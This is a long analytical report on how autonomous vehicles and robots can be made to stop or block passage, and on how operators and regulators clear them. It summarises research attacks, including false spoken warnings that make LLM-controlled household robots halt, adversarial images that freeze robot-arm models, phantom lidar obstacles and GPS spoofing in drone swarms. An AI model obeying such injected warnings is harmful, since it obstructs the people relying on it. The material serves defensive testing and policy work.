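*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) presented PlanFuzz, a tool that searches driving software for this weakness. The paper assumes an attacker who has no access to the car and can only add ordinary things to the scene, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians or other vehicles.

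A car that stops for a box in its lane is behaving properly, so the tool needs a way to recognise excessive stops. Wan and colleagues use "planning invariants", each of which specifies a driving situation, a set of conditions on nearby objects, and the decision the car should keep to while those conditions hold. For example, a car following a lane should keep going if every object around it is stationary and outside the lane. They based these rules on common driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook.

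PlanFuzz places objects at random, moves any that break the conditions to the nearest permitted position, and runs the planner. It then measures how close the planner came to changing its decision, and builds the next round from the closest cases. It took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw, compared with 208 seconds without the closeness measure. A general-purpose testing tool found none of the flaws in 24 hours.

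The researchers tested the planners in two open-source driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo (versions 3.0 and 5.0), and found nine flaws.

| Software | Situation | What the planner misjudged | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following a lane | Stationary objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Changing lanes | A vehicle following behind | Never reaches its destination |
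| Apollo | Passing a stopped vehicle | Something in front of that vehicle | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Passing a stopped vehicle | An object off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Traffic lights | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Traffic lights | A pedestrian leaving the intersection | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Apollo | Stop sign | A bicycle parked off the road | Permanent stop |
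| Autoware | Following a lane | Stationary objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Emergency stop |

Seven of the nine could therefore cause a permanent stop. The seven Apollo flaws were in both versions tested, and the researchers confirmed that they were also in version 6.0, the latest at the time.

### An open lane that counts as blocked

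The first flaw in the table comes from a width check. Apollo 5.0 adds a 0.4-metre safety buffer next to each stationary object and compares the remaining width with the car's width, which it assumes is 2.11 metres.

Suppose a lane is 2.9 metres wide and an object stands just outside each edge. The two buffers take up 0.8 metres, leaving 2.1 metres, one centimetre less than the car needs. The planner therefore treats the lane as blocked, even though it is empty and the car would have almost 40 centimetres to spare on each side. On a single-lane road, the car stops and stays there. Wan and colleagues give the example of a 2.7-metre lane, the narrowest they consider for a city, where the buffers leave only 1.9 metres.

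Autoware's buffer was three times as large, at 1.2 metres. In a simulation with two boxes beside the road, the car stopped about 10 metres in front of them and was still there 30 minutes later. The researchers read the code and confirmed that it would never have moved.

The researchers also drove a real car by hand along a 3.5-metre lane marked out in a car park, with a box and a rubbish bin beside it, and ran Autoware on the sensor recordings. The planner decided to stop in every frame. This is good evidence that the flaw doesn't depend on a simulator's perfect data, although the car never stopped by itself because a person was driving.

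Commercial robotaxis may have had the same flaws, but the evidence is less clear. Wan and colleagues cite a video of a Waymo car that was stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that did not block its way. Remote staff intervened twice and made the problem worse. The display inside the car showed the cones correctly, so the researchers suspected the planner, but Waymo had given no official explanation.

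### Why the fixes carry a risk

Only one of the nine flaws looks like a programming mistake that a patch could correct. In that one, an off-road object keeps a car from passing a stopped vehicle. The other eight come from settings or rules that somebody chose for safety.

If Apollo's developers halved the buffer to 0.2 metres, the car would have 2.5 metres in the 2.9-metre lane and 2.3 metres in the 2.7-metre lane, enough to get through both. But it would also pass closer to a child stepping out from behind a box. Wan and colleagues suggest making the buffer depend on speed, because a slower car needs less room. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 26 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour, but only 1.6 metres from 8 kilometres per hour. It could use the smaller buffer only at low speed.

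The right buffer also depends on the car's size and the road's condition, and the researchers left the design of such a rule to future work. They also suggest detecting suspicious arrangements of objects, such as two boxes on opposite sides of a lane. A detector could alert the operator, but the car would still have to decide whether to drive between the boxes.

### Phantom obstacles

In all nine flaws, the planner had correct information about real objects. An attacker can also send false signals to a car's sensors so that the car detects an obstacle that does not exist. In 2019, Yulong Cao and colleagues studied this for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. In simulations using an early version of Apollo, a phantom vehicle made a moving car brake hard, and another kept a stopped car waiting after the traffic light had turned green.

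A phantom obstacle is false information, but the drivers behind the car are stuck behind a real vehicle.

Comparing sensors helps, but it has a price. Suppose a car has two independent sensors, and each misses 1 in 1,000 real obstacles.

| The car stops when | Real obstacles missed | Sensors an attacker must fool |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports an obstacle | About 1 in 1,000,000 | One |
| Both sensors report an obstacle | About 1 in 500 | Both |

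The rule that is harder to exploit misses about 2,000 times as many real obstacles. As a compromise, the car can slow down when one sensor reports an object, and stop when the other sensor reports it too or when the car gets too close to be sure of stopping in time. Slowing down gives the car a few more seconds to check whether the object stays in the same place as the car approaches.

Wan and colleagues expect that an attacker who could also tamper with sensors would find more planning flaws than they did, but they did not test this. They also point out that tampering with sensors requires special equipment or inside access, which makes it less practical than placing a cardboard box.

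### Learned planners

Developers can find a faulty width check by reading the code, but they can't find a learned planner's faults this way because its decisions come from training. Research on newer systems suggests that false visual cues can affect these planners too.

*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) tested VAD, a learned driving model that plans a path directly from camera images. The researchers altered images to make a separate mapping model detect nonexistent road boundaries, then gave the same images to VAD. VAD's planned path moved by about 0.45 metres on average. If all of that movement were sideways, a 2.11-metre-wide car centred in a 2.9-metre lane would cross the line by about five centimetres. This result measures how far the path moved, so it is only indirect evidence about stopping.

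*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that altered images can make robot arms stop moving. It tested OpenVLA and two similar models, all of which have an output that means "finished" or "do nothing". Barely visible changes to the images caused the models to produce that output.

| Model | Attempts in which the model froze | With random noise instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 95.4% | 8.3% |
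| SpatialVLA | 73.3% | 0% |
| π0 | 59.8% | 0% |

Random noise of the same strength rarely had this effect, so a test that only adds noise to a robot's camera would probably miss the weakness. A frozen robot also tends to stay frozen because it keeps seeing the same image, whereas moving would change its view and the alteration may stop working. It looks like a robot that has finished its job or is on standby, so a monitor that only checks for errors may not react.

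The attack required full access to the model's internals and the ability to change its camera images, and the tests used standard simulated tasks. The attack is therefore a much less likely cause of a blocked corridor than an object left beside the robot's path.

### False positions that spread through a drone swarm

A false reading on one robot can also disrupt the honest robots around it. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) studies this in swarms whose drones share their positions by radio. An attacker gives one drone a false GPS position, the drone shares it as its true position, and its neighbours react to it.

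Each drone steers to reach its destination, avoid collisions and stay in formation. Suppose a drone is steering right at 1 metre per second to avoid a tree. To stay in formation with a neighbour on its left, it also corrects leftward by 0.1 metres per second for every metre by which the gap between them is too wide. If the gap is 2 metres too wide, the correction is 0.2 metres per second, and the drone still moves right at 0.8. If an error in the neighbour's reported position makes the gap appear another 10 metres wider, the correction becomes 1.2 metres per second, and the drone moves left at 0.2, towards the tree.

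Yao and colleagues built a tool to search for such cases in two well-known methods of controlling swarms. One, based on the Vicsek algorithm, prioritizes the formation, while the other, the Olfati-Saber algorithm, prioritizes avoiding collisions. The team ran 100 simulated missions for each combination of swarm size and position error. The table shows the share of missions in which the tool found a way to make an honest drone crash or stop making progress.

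| Drones in the swarm | Vicsek, 5 m error | Vicsek, 10 m error | Olfati-Saber, 5 m error | Olfati-Saber, 10 m error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 49% | 61% | 75% |
| 10 | 42% | 65% | 87% | 99% |
| 15 | 83% | 94% | 97% | 100% |

Larger swarms were more vulnerable, probably because they were denser. Drones using the Vicsek algorithm hit an obstacle, while those using Olfati-Saber hit one another. In one type of Olfati-Saber case, the attack first caused a blockage when a drone, hemmed in by its neighbours, stopped in front of an obstacle. Another drone then flew into the stopped drone.

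These percentages are not the chances that a single attack would succeed, because the tool could try many combinations of drones and timings in each mission. The researchers created the false positions in software, without radio equipment, and left out wind and other disturbances. They assumed the attacker knew the swarm's route and control algorithm.

An earlier version of the tool found vulnerabilities in 21% to 74% of the Vicsek missions, depending on the setting, but in none of the Olfati-Saber missions. The improved version found them in at least 61% of the Olfati-Saber missions, so a testing tool that finds no vulnerabilities may have missed them.

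Blocklists and detectors are poorly suited to this attack. Many detectors for single drones ignore errors below 10 metres because ordinary satellite positioning can be that far off. Every drone also receives the same false position, so the team has no conflicting reports to notice, and the drone that crashes is not the one whose position is false. Yao and colleagues recommend checking satellite positions against other sensors on the drone, allowing for position errors when tuning the controls, and protecting a swarm more strictly when its route passes close to obstacles.

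### Robots that obey spoken warnings

A robot that listens for warnings faces the same dilemma as a car with a safety buffer, because a false warning can use the same words as a real one. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* tested whether written instructions to the robot's language model could solve this. A simulated household robot received a picture of a room, a task and a transcript of its microphone audio, then chose its next action.

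The researchers compared seven sets of instructions on four models. The table compares the ordinary instructions with instructions to treat all audio as unreliable, using the five false warnings that worked best. "Any disruption" includes stopping, needlessly calling a person, and acknowledging the warning instead of getting on with the task.

| Model | Stopped, ordinary instructions | Stopped, told to distrust audio | Any disruption, told to distrust audio |
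|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 70% | 2% | 27% |
| InternVL3.5 | 45% | 30% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL | 84% | 10% | 98% |

The instruction reduced stops in all four models. But Qwen3-VL mostly acknowledged warnings instead of stopping, and a robot that keeps doing this in a doorway still blocks it. Qwen3-VL often acknowledged without an attack too, and only about 32 of the 98 percentage points were due to the false warnings. More seriously, the instruction left all four models responding to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. None of the seven sets of instructions reliably kept the robot both working and responding to real danger.

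Several different warnings together worked better than one repeated, stopping Gemini-3-Flash in 98.3% of cases. The models seem to have treated them as independent confirmation, as a safety engineer would treat warnings from separate sensors, even though these all came through one microphone. Removing safety training from one model barely changed how often it stopped (14.5%, compared with 13.8% before), so the weakness seems to lie in how the models follow instructions generally.

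The researchers recommend that the system identify the speaker before passing the words to the language model, and that safety decisions not depend on the model alone. False warnings about things a camera could check seldom worked, so access to other readings, such as motor temperature, would probably also help. A hospital would still want a robot to stop when a stranger shouts. The robot could stop at once, check its own sensors, and then move slowly to a bay if they show nothing wrong.

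These were single decisions and short conversations in a simulation, so they don't show how long a real robot would stay stopped. If many robots use the same speech-to-text service, an attacker who compromised it could send false warnings to all of them and possibly stop the whole fleet.

Huang, V B and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* that robots driven by language models have also been induced to take harmful physical actions.

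### Traffic cones and false taxi orders

People have stopped or misdirected real vehicles without access to the vehicles' software. In July 2023, members of Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that campaigns against cars, began placing traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). The cars stopped and, according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, stayed there until a technician came to reset them.

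The protest was small. A reporter from Mission Local followed four members on the night of 8 July, the group's fourth outing that week, and saw them finish with their third car. KQED reported that around that time Waymo had about 100 cars on the city's streets and Cruise had 100 by day and 300 by night. The protesters wanted attention more than gridlock, and one organiser told a reporter that they thought a cone on a car was "a funny image that could captivate people".

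Neither Cruise nor Waymo told KQED why the cones stopped their cars. Futurism repeated a report that the cones blocked the lidar on the roof. If so, the cars were right to stop, because they couldn't detect their surroundings. A smaller safety buffer would not have helped, but the cars might have been able to check their sensors and resume once someone removed the cone. General Motors ended its funding for Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo has changed its cars since 2023, so its cars may now respond differently to cones.

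Even a few stopped cars can block traffic at a chokepoint. Later that month, Safe Street Rebel posted that two Cruise cars had stalled at opposite ends of a block, trapping the drivers between them. The group blamed Cruise, and it isn't clear whether cones were involved.

On 1 September 2022, attackers used false orders to send several dozen Yandex taxis to the same part of Moscow, Newsweek reported. The resulting jam stopped traffic on part of a main road for about 40 minutes, according to Engadget's *Anonymous claims responsibility for Moscow traffic jam tied to app exploit*. The hacking group Anonymous claimed responsibility. Yandex said it had fixed the flaw, and VOI's *Moscow Traffic Concluding Hackers Call Online Taxis At The Same Time* reports that the company also mentioned an algorithm to detect such attacks.

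The taxis had human drivers, who could see the jam and turn round. A driverless fleet might keep sending cars to the address until its software detected that none were arriving. If each car takes up 7 metres in a queue, 36 cars fill a lane for about 250 metres, even when every car is working correctly. The local limits on fleet density described earlier would also reduce this harm.

### Comparing the attacks and testing for them

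The attacks differ greatly in what they require, and the evidence of real obstruction is strongest for the two that need no knowledge of how a robot plans.

| Attack | Access needed | Robots affected | Duration | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects beside a lane | The roadside | One at a time | Until someone intervenes; over 30 minutes in simulation | Simulation and recordings from a real car |
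| Phantom obstacle | Special equipment near the car | One at a time | Probably as long as the false signal | Simulation |
| Altered camera image | The model's internals and its camera input | One at a time | As long as the altered image stays in view | Simulation |
| False position in a swarm | Radio equipment and knowledge of the route | One directly, its neighbours indirectly | Not measured for stops | Simulation |
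| False spoken warning | The robot's microphone or speech service | One, or all that share the service | Not measured | Simulated decisions |
| Cone on a robotaxi | The outside of the car | A few in a night | Until a technician resets the car | Real events |
| False taxi orders | The ordering system | Several dozen | About 40 minutes | Real event with human drivers |

A developer can start with the width check, which needs only a tape measure. A hospital robot 0.7 metres wide with a buffer of 0.4 metres on each side needs 1.5 metres of clear width. A trolley 0.6 metres wide against one wall of the 2.4-metre corridor leaves 1.8 metres, so the robot goes past. A second trolley opposite leaves only 1.2 metres. The robot would still fit, with 25 centimetres on each side, but its planner treats the corridor as blocked because there is no room for the full buffer. The developer should list every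 place where this could happen and decide in advance whether the robot should creep through, turn back or wait somewhere else.

The next step is to write planning invariants for the site, such as "a person standing inside a side room does not stop the robot", and use a tool to search for violations. Each invariant needs a matching test in which the person steps out, so that making the robot less cautious doesn't make it dangerous. For robots that take spoken input, test results should include responses to both real and false warnings, and should count every kind of disruption, not only complete stops.

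Developers should also look for waits that never end. Apollo had time limits at stop signs, but parked bicycles could still keep a car waiting forever. Developers can test for these waits by leaving each kind of object in place for an hour, then removing it and checking whether the robot resumes without a technician.

To test a fleet, the developer can feed a false position, a phantom obstacle or a burst of orders into a simulation and record how many other robots stop, and where. The developer needs to repeat these tests after each software update, on the version the robots will run.

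## Clearing a stopped robot: who acts, how fast, under which rules

Whatever made a robot stop, a person usually has to get it moving again or remove it. The clearance time is the total time it takes to notice the blockage, reach someone who can act, decide what to do, and move the robot.

Suppose a driverless taxi stops across the exit of a fire station. The times below are invented to show how the total time to clear it depends on the method.

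| Stage | Remote staff move the car | Police officer drives it away | Tow truck removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the blockage | 20 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Reach someone who can act | 30 s | 2 min | 30 s |
| Decide | 1 min | 10 s | 1 min |
| Move the car | 30 s | 1 min | 25 min |
| Total | 2 min 20 s | 3 min 30 s | 26 min 50 s |

If the operator answered the phone 20 seconds sooner, remote staff would clear the car in two minutes. Answering that much sooner would barely shorten the wait for a tow truck. To shorten that wait significantly, the operator would have to keep a truck nearby.

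Some stages can also overlap. If remote staff spend five minutes trying to restart a car before ordering the truck, the exit may stay blocked for over half an hour. Ordering the truck at the start, and cancelling it if the restart works, shortens the worst case by five minutes but causes some wasted trips.

### What the reported times measure

Shortly after 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, a Waymo robotaxi blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. The car was picking up a passenger, according to Axios' *Feds to Waymo no more excuses* (2026). Askhoma's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* puts the delay at two minutes. The ambulance had to reverse and take another route.

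Volny's Czech news report *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře* adds that a police officer later took over the car and parked it in a garage. Between 2:10 and 2:30, firefighters reported up to five more Waymo cars blocking emergency vehicles nearby.

The two minutes seem to be the ambulance's delay, not the time taken to clear the car, because the ambulance left before the officer moved the car. None of these accounts gives the time the street reopened.

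The Austin case also shows why an operator may be slow to notice an obstruction. A robotaxi that stops for a passenger looks normal on a monitoring screen until an ambulance arrives behind it. For the operator to find out, either the car has to recognise the ambulance or somebody has to call.

The best-known figure for how long it takes to reach the operator comes from the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, testified in March that Waymo had kept one of her staff on hold for nearly an hour, according to Futurism, citing SFGATE. This is one official's account of one call, and it doesn't include the time taken to move a car. Carroll also said police had helped clear Waymo cars from at least four intersections by calling the company, calling a tow truck or moving the cars themselves.

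Evidence about San Francisco's fire stations is weaker. AI Directory's *First responders say Waymo robotaxis delays emergencies*, a second-hand summary, reports that the head of the fire department said Waymo cars now frequently block station exits, but it gives no count or durations. Even a short blockage there could be serious, since every engine inside has to leave through the exit.

Police sometimes stop a robot without contacting its operator. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway while they cleared debris, and a Waymo car tried to get past. Several officers closed the gap with their patrol cars, according to Potter in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. Blocking the car was the quickest way to control it. The agency had no contact with Waymo before or afterwards.

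### Comparing the tools

| Tool | Delay it shortens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated phone line | Reaching the operator | Needs enough staff when many people call at once |
| Voice link in the car | Reaching the operator | Someone has to walk up to the car |
| Responder override | Reaching, deciding and moving | Takes a responder away from the emergency, and others may misuse it |
| Order to keep out of an area | None for a car that cannot move; prevents further blockages | Needs a working link to the fleet |
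| Operator's field crew | Moving | Has to travel to the car |
| Tow truck | Moving a car that cannot drive | Usually the slowest |

A phone line needs enough staff for emergencies, when calls can pile up just as the cars' requests for help do. The operator should assign separate staff to each, because a power cut makes both queues grow at once.

A keep-out order, which California law calls an emergency geofencing message, tells an operator to clear its vehicles from an area and send no more in. Dispatchers can send one order instead of calling about each car. If Austin's dispatchers had been able to send one at 2:10, and Waymo had taken two minutes to pass it on, it might have kept away some of the five later cars, though it would not have helped the ambulance that was already stuck.

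The cars also need somewhere to go. If 20 taxis leave a closed area and wait at its edge, they may block the street that the next ambulance needs. An operator can avoid this by sending them to parking places well away from the approach roads.

Field crews can do work that otherwise falls to the police. If n crews are scattered at random over a city of area A, the average straight-line distance to the nearest one is about ½√(A/n). In a city of 120 square kilometres, that is 2.7 kilometres with four crews and 1.4 kilometres with 16. At 15 kilometres per hour in heavy traffic, those distances would take about 11 and 5½ minutes respectively. Because halving the travel time takes four times as many crews, it is worth placing crews near hospitals and fire stations first.

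Whoever arrives has to know how to handle the vehicle. Trefz, Ivie and colleagues (2025), in *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, a study for the Texas transport department, developed a guide to help responders recognise and deal with automated vehicles.

### An override that others could misuse

An override lets someone at the scene switch off the automated driving, then immobilise the car or drive it away. It is most useful when remote staff are overloaded. But a thief could use it to steal the car, and an attacker could use it to block a hospital entrance with the car.

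The risk that an access code leaks grows with the number of people who share it. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 emergency responders. If they all used one code, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 97% (1 − 0.9999^35,000). Personal codes would leak just as often, but the operator could cancel a leaked one without locking out the other responders.

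| Limit on the override | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Remote staff unlock one car for one verified caller | Most use of stolen codes | Fails if the link is down or the staff are busy |
| Personal badges that work only in one district | Use of a stolen badge elsewhere | Shuts out crews who come from another district to help |
| Walking pace only, for up to 100 metres | Ramming and most theft | An officer can't drive the car to a distant garage |
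| A record of every use | Repeated misuse, if someone checks | Does not stop the first misuse |

Remote unlocking alone would be a poor choice, because the failure that stops the cars may also keep responders from moving them. It would be better to let remote staff grant responders full control when staff are available, and otherwise let responders use a local badge to move the car at walking pace. At 5 kilometres per hour, a car covers 100 metres in 72 seconds, which is far enough to clear most intersections and station exits.

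Remote staff need limits too. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), an opinion article, argues that regulators should know what a remote helper can authorise, how the company logs it, and how quickly it can withdraw that authority.

Keep-out orders carry a similar risk. California allows officials to send them by any commonly available means of communication, so an operator that doesn't check the sender could obey a forged one. A forged order could empty one district of taxis or crowd them into another, as the false orders did in Moscow. The operator and each emergency agency should agree in advance on a way to verify messages.

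### Who should have to move the car

Carroll told the March hearing that police and firefighters were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo's cars, which she called untenable. When city supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked what the company would do about it, Waymo's representative cited an online programme that had trained 1,000 local responders. Mahmood replied that this only trained the city's staff to do the company's job better.

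Waymo answered that first responders had asked for the ability to move its cars. A spokesperson said the company does not want responders moving cars to be the default and first tries to have the car leave the lane by itself.

Both accounts can be true, since a firefighter may want to be able to move a car that blocks a hydrant and still object to moving a dozen during a power cut. If each car takes ten minutes, a dozen take a firefighter two hours. Jonathan Morrison, head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, told TTNews (2026) that responders don't bring extra people to an emergency.

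Responders should therefore be allowed to move a car, but the company should remain responsible for moving it. A city can check whether the company is doing so by recording who cleared each blockage. If responders move more than a small share of the cars, the company needs more field crews or cars that stop in better places. The city could also bill the company for the responders' time.

### California's deadlines and penalties

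California's requirements are the most detailed of those compared here. California Vehicle Code *§ 38751* (2024) took effect on 1 July 2026 and applies to vehicles operating with no human operator on board. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted matching regulations in April.

| Company's duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Have a person answer the emergency phone line | 30 seconds |
| Connect an official who uses the car's voice link to a person | 30 seconds |
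| Direct the fleet to leave or avoid an area after a keep-out order | 2 minutes |
| Give an agency what it needs to start sending such orders | 30 business days |
| Pass a police notice of a traffic violation to the DMV | 72 hours, or 24 hours for priority cases |

The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. But the statute sets no deadline for moving the car, so a company could answer in 30 seconds, spend ten minutes deciding, and still meet the phone requirement.

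Under the statute, the company has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave the area. In gridlock, the cars may take much longer to get out. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* incorrectly describes the limit as a deadline for clearing the vehicles.

The law leaves out some emergency responders and vehicles. If a car has an override, the company must give police and firefighters access to it in an emergency and train them to use it. The clause doesn't name ambulance crews, so a crew that isn't part of a fire department may need a remote operator's permission. Commercial vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more, except certain passenger vehicles, are exempt from the voice-link and override-access requirements.

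The California DMV enforces compliance mainly through permits. It may not renew a permit or approve a larger operating area unless the company certifies that it complies. Under its *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the DMV can also cut the number of cars in an area, shorten their hours or require a person on board. It normally gives 30 days' notice before suspending a permit, but can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard.

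Police in California can write a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The notice is a record for the DMV to act on, not a fine. Under the California Vehicle Code's *§ 38752*, it creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest it. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told ABC7 News in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a large company. He thinks what happens afterwards matters more.

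Three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone on 5 November 2026, and the encounter with the highway patrol followed a day later. On 11 November, the DMV used its power to impose an immediate restriction to bar Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended its freeway rides in every market (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

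The ban remains until Waymo shows it has corrected the problems. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the company must provide evidence of how its cars respond to emergency vehicles as well as construction zones. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo also recalled its cars on 20 November for a software update covering closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic.

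The DMV can act within days, but the hazard it named was cars entering places where people were working. It has not yet shown whether it would respond the same way to a series of blocked ambulances.

### The federal letter and what followed

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. The agency had documented cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares and cones. It called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases.

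The size of the fleets supports NHTSA's view. If a robotaxi encountered an emergency vehicle on only 1 trip in 1,000, a company running 500,000 trips a week would have 500 such encounters in that time. Each scene may be unusual in its details, but a fleet of that size would encounter one every day.

The letter has little legal force of its own. It names no company, sets no performance standard and only asks developers to bring solutions to meetings by the end of July (Fischer 2026, *Green Lights and Red Flags*). There seems to be no public account of what they proposed. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* reported in mid-July that NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation into the problem. The investigation NHTSA opened in November concerns Waymo cars that pass stopped school buses, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety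 violations*.

On 30 July, NHTSA announced work on a national performance standard for automated vehicles and on its first new guidance since 2017, which will cover emergency responders and remote assistance. In the same package, it allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, before it had settled how such fleets should behave at emergencies.

A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would go further. According to Fischer, it includes a nationwide phone line with a 30-second limit, keep-out orders lasting up to 72 hours, and civil penalties for companies that fail to comply. NHTSA would have two years to write minimum standards. The bill resembles California's law. Congress had only just received it when Fischer wrote.

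On 14 September, after the letter, an empty Waymo car held up an Austin fire engine that was trying to enter a hotel driveway, according to AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck*, which summarises a guest's video. One incident doesn't show whether such cases have become more or less common.

### Texas and China

Texas introduced its own rules in 2026 after robotaxis had blocked first responders. The rules require companies to hold a licence and have an emergency response plan, and they strengthen state oversight (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). Volny reports that the owner or permit holder is liable for traffic violations when the automated system is driving, and that the state can restrict, suspend or revoke a permit. An emergency response plan is useful only if it sets response times, so an operator or city in Texas should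 check which times the plan commits the company to.

Texas and California regulate robotaxis at the state level. Local fire and police departments can generally only ask companies to change how they operate. California's keep-out orders are an exception, because a local official can issue one directly.

China took a much broader step a few weeks after the Wuhan stoppage, suspending new permits nationwide, according to a Bloomberg report that Gioino cited in May 2026. The suspension kept companies from adding cars, starting tests or entering more cities. This limits how many cars a future fault can stop, but it doesn't help clear existing cars faster when they stop, and it restricts companies that had no part in the failure.

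### Exits, corridors and pavements

The strictest requirements about passage for indoor robots come from rules written for furniture and equipment. The US workplace safety regulation on exit routes, 29 CFR 1910.37, requires employers to keep these routes unobstructed and forbids placing equipment in them, even temporarily. Parking a robot in an exit route would seem to break this rule. It is less clear whether a robot that drives along the route or breaks down in it also violates the rule.

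US hospitals that treat Medicare patients follow the 2012 Life Safety Code, a fire safety standard. It allows certain wheeled equipment in corridors if at least 5 feet (1.52 metres) stays clear and the hospital's fire plan covers how staff will move it. In the 2.4-metre corridor from the earlier examples, a robot that stops against the wall leaves 1.7 metres, which is enough, but one that stops in the middle leaves too little on either side.

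The code lists the kinds of equipment it allows, such as carts in use. It doesn't mention delivery robots, so the hospital should ask its fire inspector whether they count.

ISO 3691-4, a safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, and R15.08, a US safety standard for industrial mobile robots, deal mainly with hazards such as collisions and crushing. A robot can prevent a collision by stopping in a doorway, so certification to these standards is not evidence that it will keep doorways clear.

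In the US, the Americans with Disabilities Act sets a minimum width of 36 inches (91.5 centimetres) for most accessible routes and requires many public bodies and businesses to keep those routes usable. It allows temporary interruptions for maintenance or repairs, with no fixed time limit. Some states have separate laws for delivery robots on pavements. A 2019 Texas law, for instance, forbids them to obstruct pedestrians unreasonably but does not specify how long a robot may stand on a kerb ramp before that becomes unreasonable.

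These rules specify widths but not clearance times, so each site has to set its own time limit. A hospital could require that staff be able to clear any robot from a corridor within one minute, without a password or a phone call. Whether they can do so depends largely on the brakes. Sliding a 150-kilogram robot with locked wheels across a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6 takes about 880 newtons of force, more than most people can manage alone. If a lever releases the brakes and the wheels roll with a coefficient of 0.02, the force needed falls to about 30 newtons.

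When the fire alarm sounds, the hospital's robots should drive to the nearest bay outside the exit routes, and a robot already in a doorway should continue through it. They should not simply stop, because a robot standing in a fire door keeps it from closing. Staff should practise moving a robot that fails to clear the way.

### Do human drivers block responders less often?

Human drivers block ambulances too, and NHTSA's letter notes that they can face fines or jail for it. But there seems to be no published rate for human drivers that would allow a fair comparison with robotaxis.

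Streetsblog USA cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which Waymo cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, but adds that such figures don't count blocked responders. A car that stops whenever it is unsure may avoid crashes but get in the way more often.

Complaints are also an unreliable measure of how often robotaxis block emergency vehicles, because people notice a driverless car, film it and know which company to blame, while hardly anyone reports an ordinary driver who is slow to pull over. A California State Assembly analysis does describe Cruise robotaxis blocking emergency responders in August 2023. But a list of incidents can't establish a rate without a count of the times robotaxis met an emergency vehicle and got out of the way.

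A fair comparison would count such encounters for both kinds of driver and time every delay. The following figures are invented.

| | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with an emergency vehicle | 98,000 | 2,000 |
| Times the car blocked it | 490 | 10 |
| Average delay | 10 s | 2 min |
| Total delay | 82 min | 20 min |
| Delay per 1,000 encounters | 50 s | 10 min |

In this example, human drivers and robotaxis each block an emergency vehicle in 0.5% of encounters, so a study that compared only blockage rates would find no difference. But a robotaxi causes 12 times as much delay per encounter because it waits for help, while a person who has stopped in the wrong place usually moves within seconds. Human drivers still cause most of the total delay because there are so many more of them.

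Ten blockages are also too few to estimate a precise rate. If they occurred independently, the true average could plausibly be between about 5 and 18, so robotaxis might block responders anywhere from half to almost twice as often as human drivers.

Reports required by California's new rules will supply part of the data. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists vehicle immobilisations and miles travelled among the things companies must report. The reports won't cover human drivers, and they may omit a car like the one in Austin if a stop for a passenger doesn't count as an immobilisation.

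Cities could collect the rest themselves, with cameras and location records from ambulances and fire engines. Researchers would need to review a random sample of all emergency runs, including those without a complaint, and compare robotaxis with human drivers on the same streets at the same hours. Without that matching, a fleet that works mainly in crowded nightlife districts would look worse than it is. Even a fairly small sample could reveal a twelvefold difference in delay, but detecting a slight difference in how often robotaxis and human drivers block responders would require far more runs.
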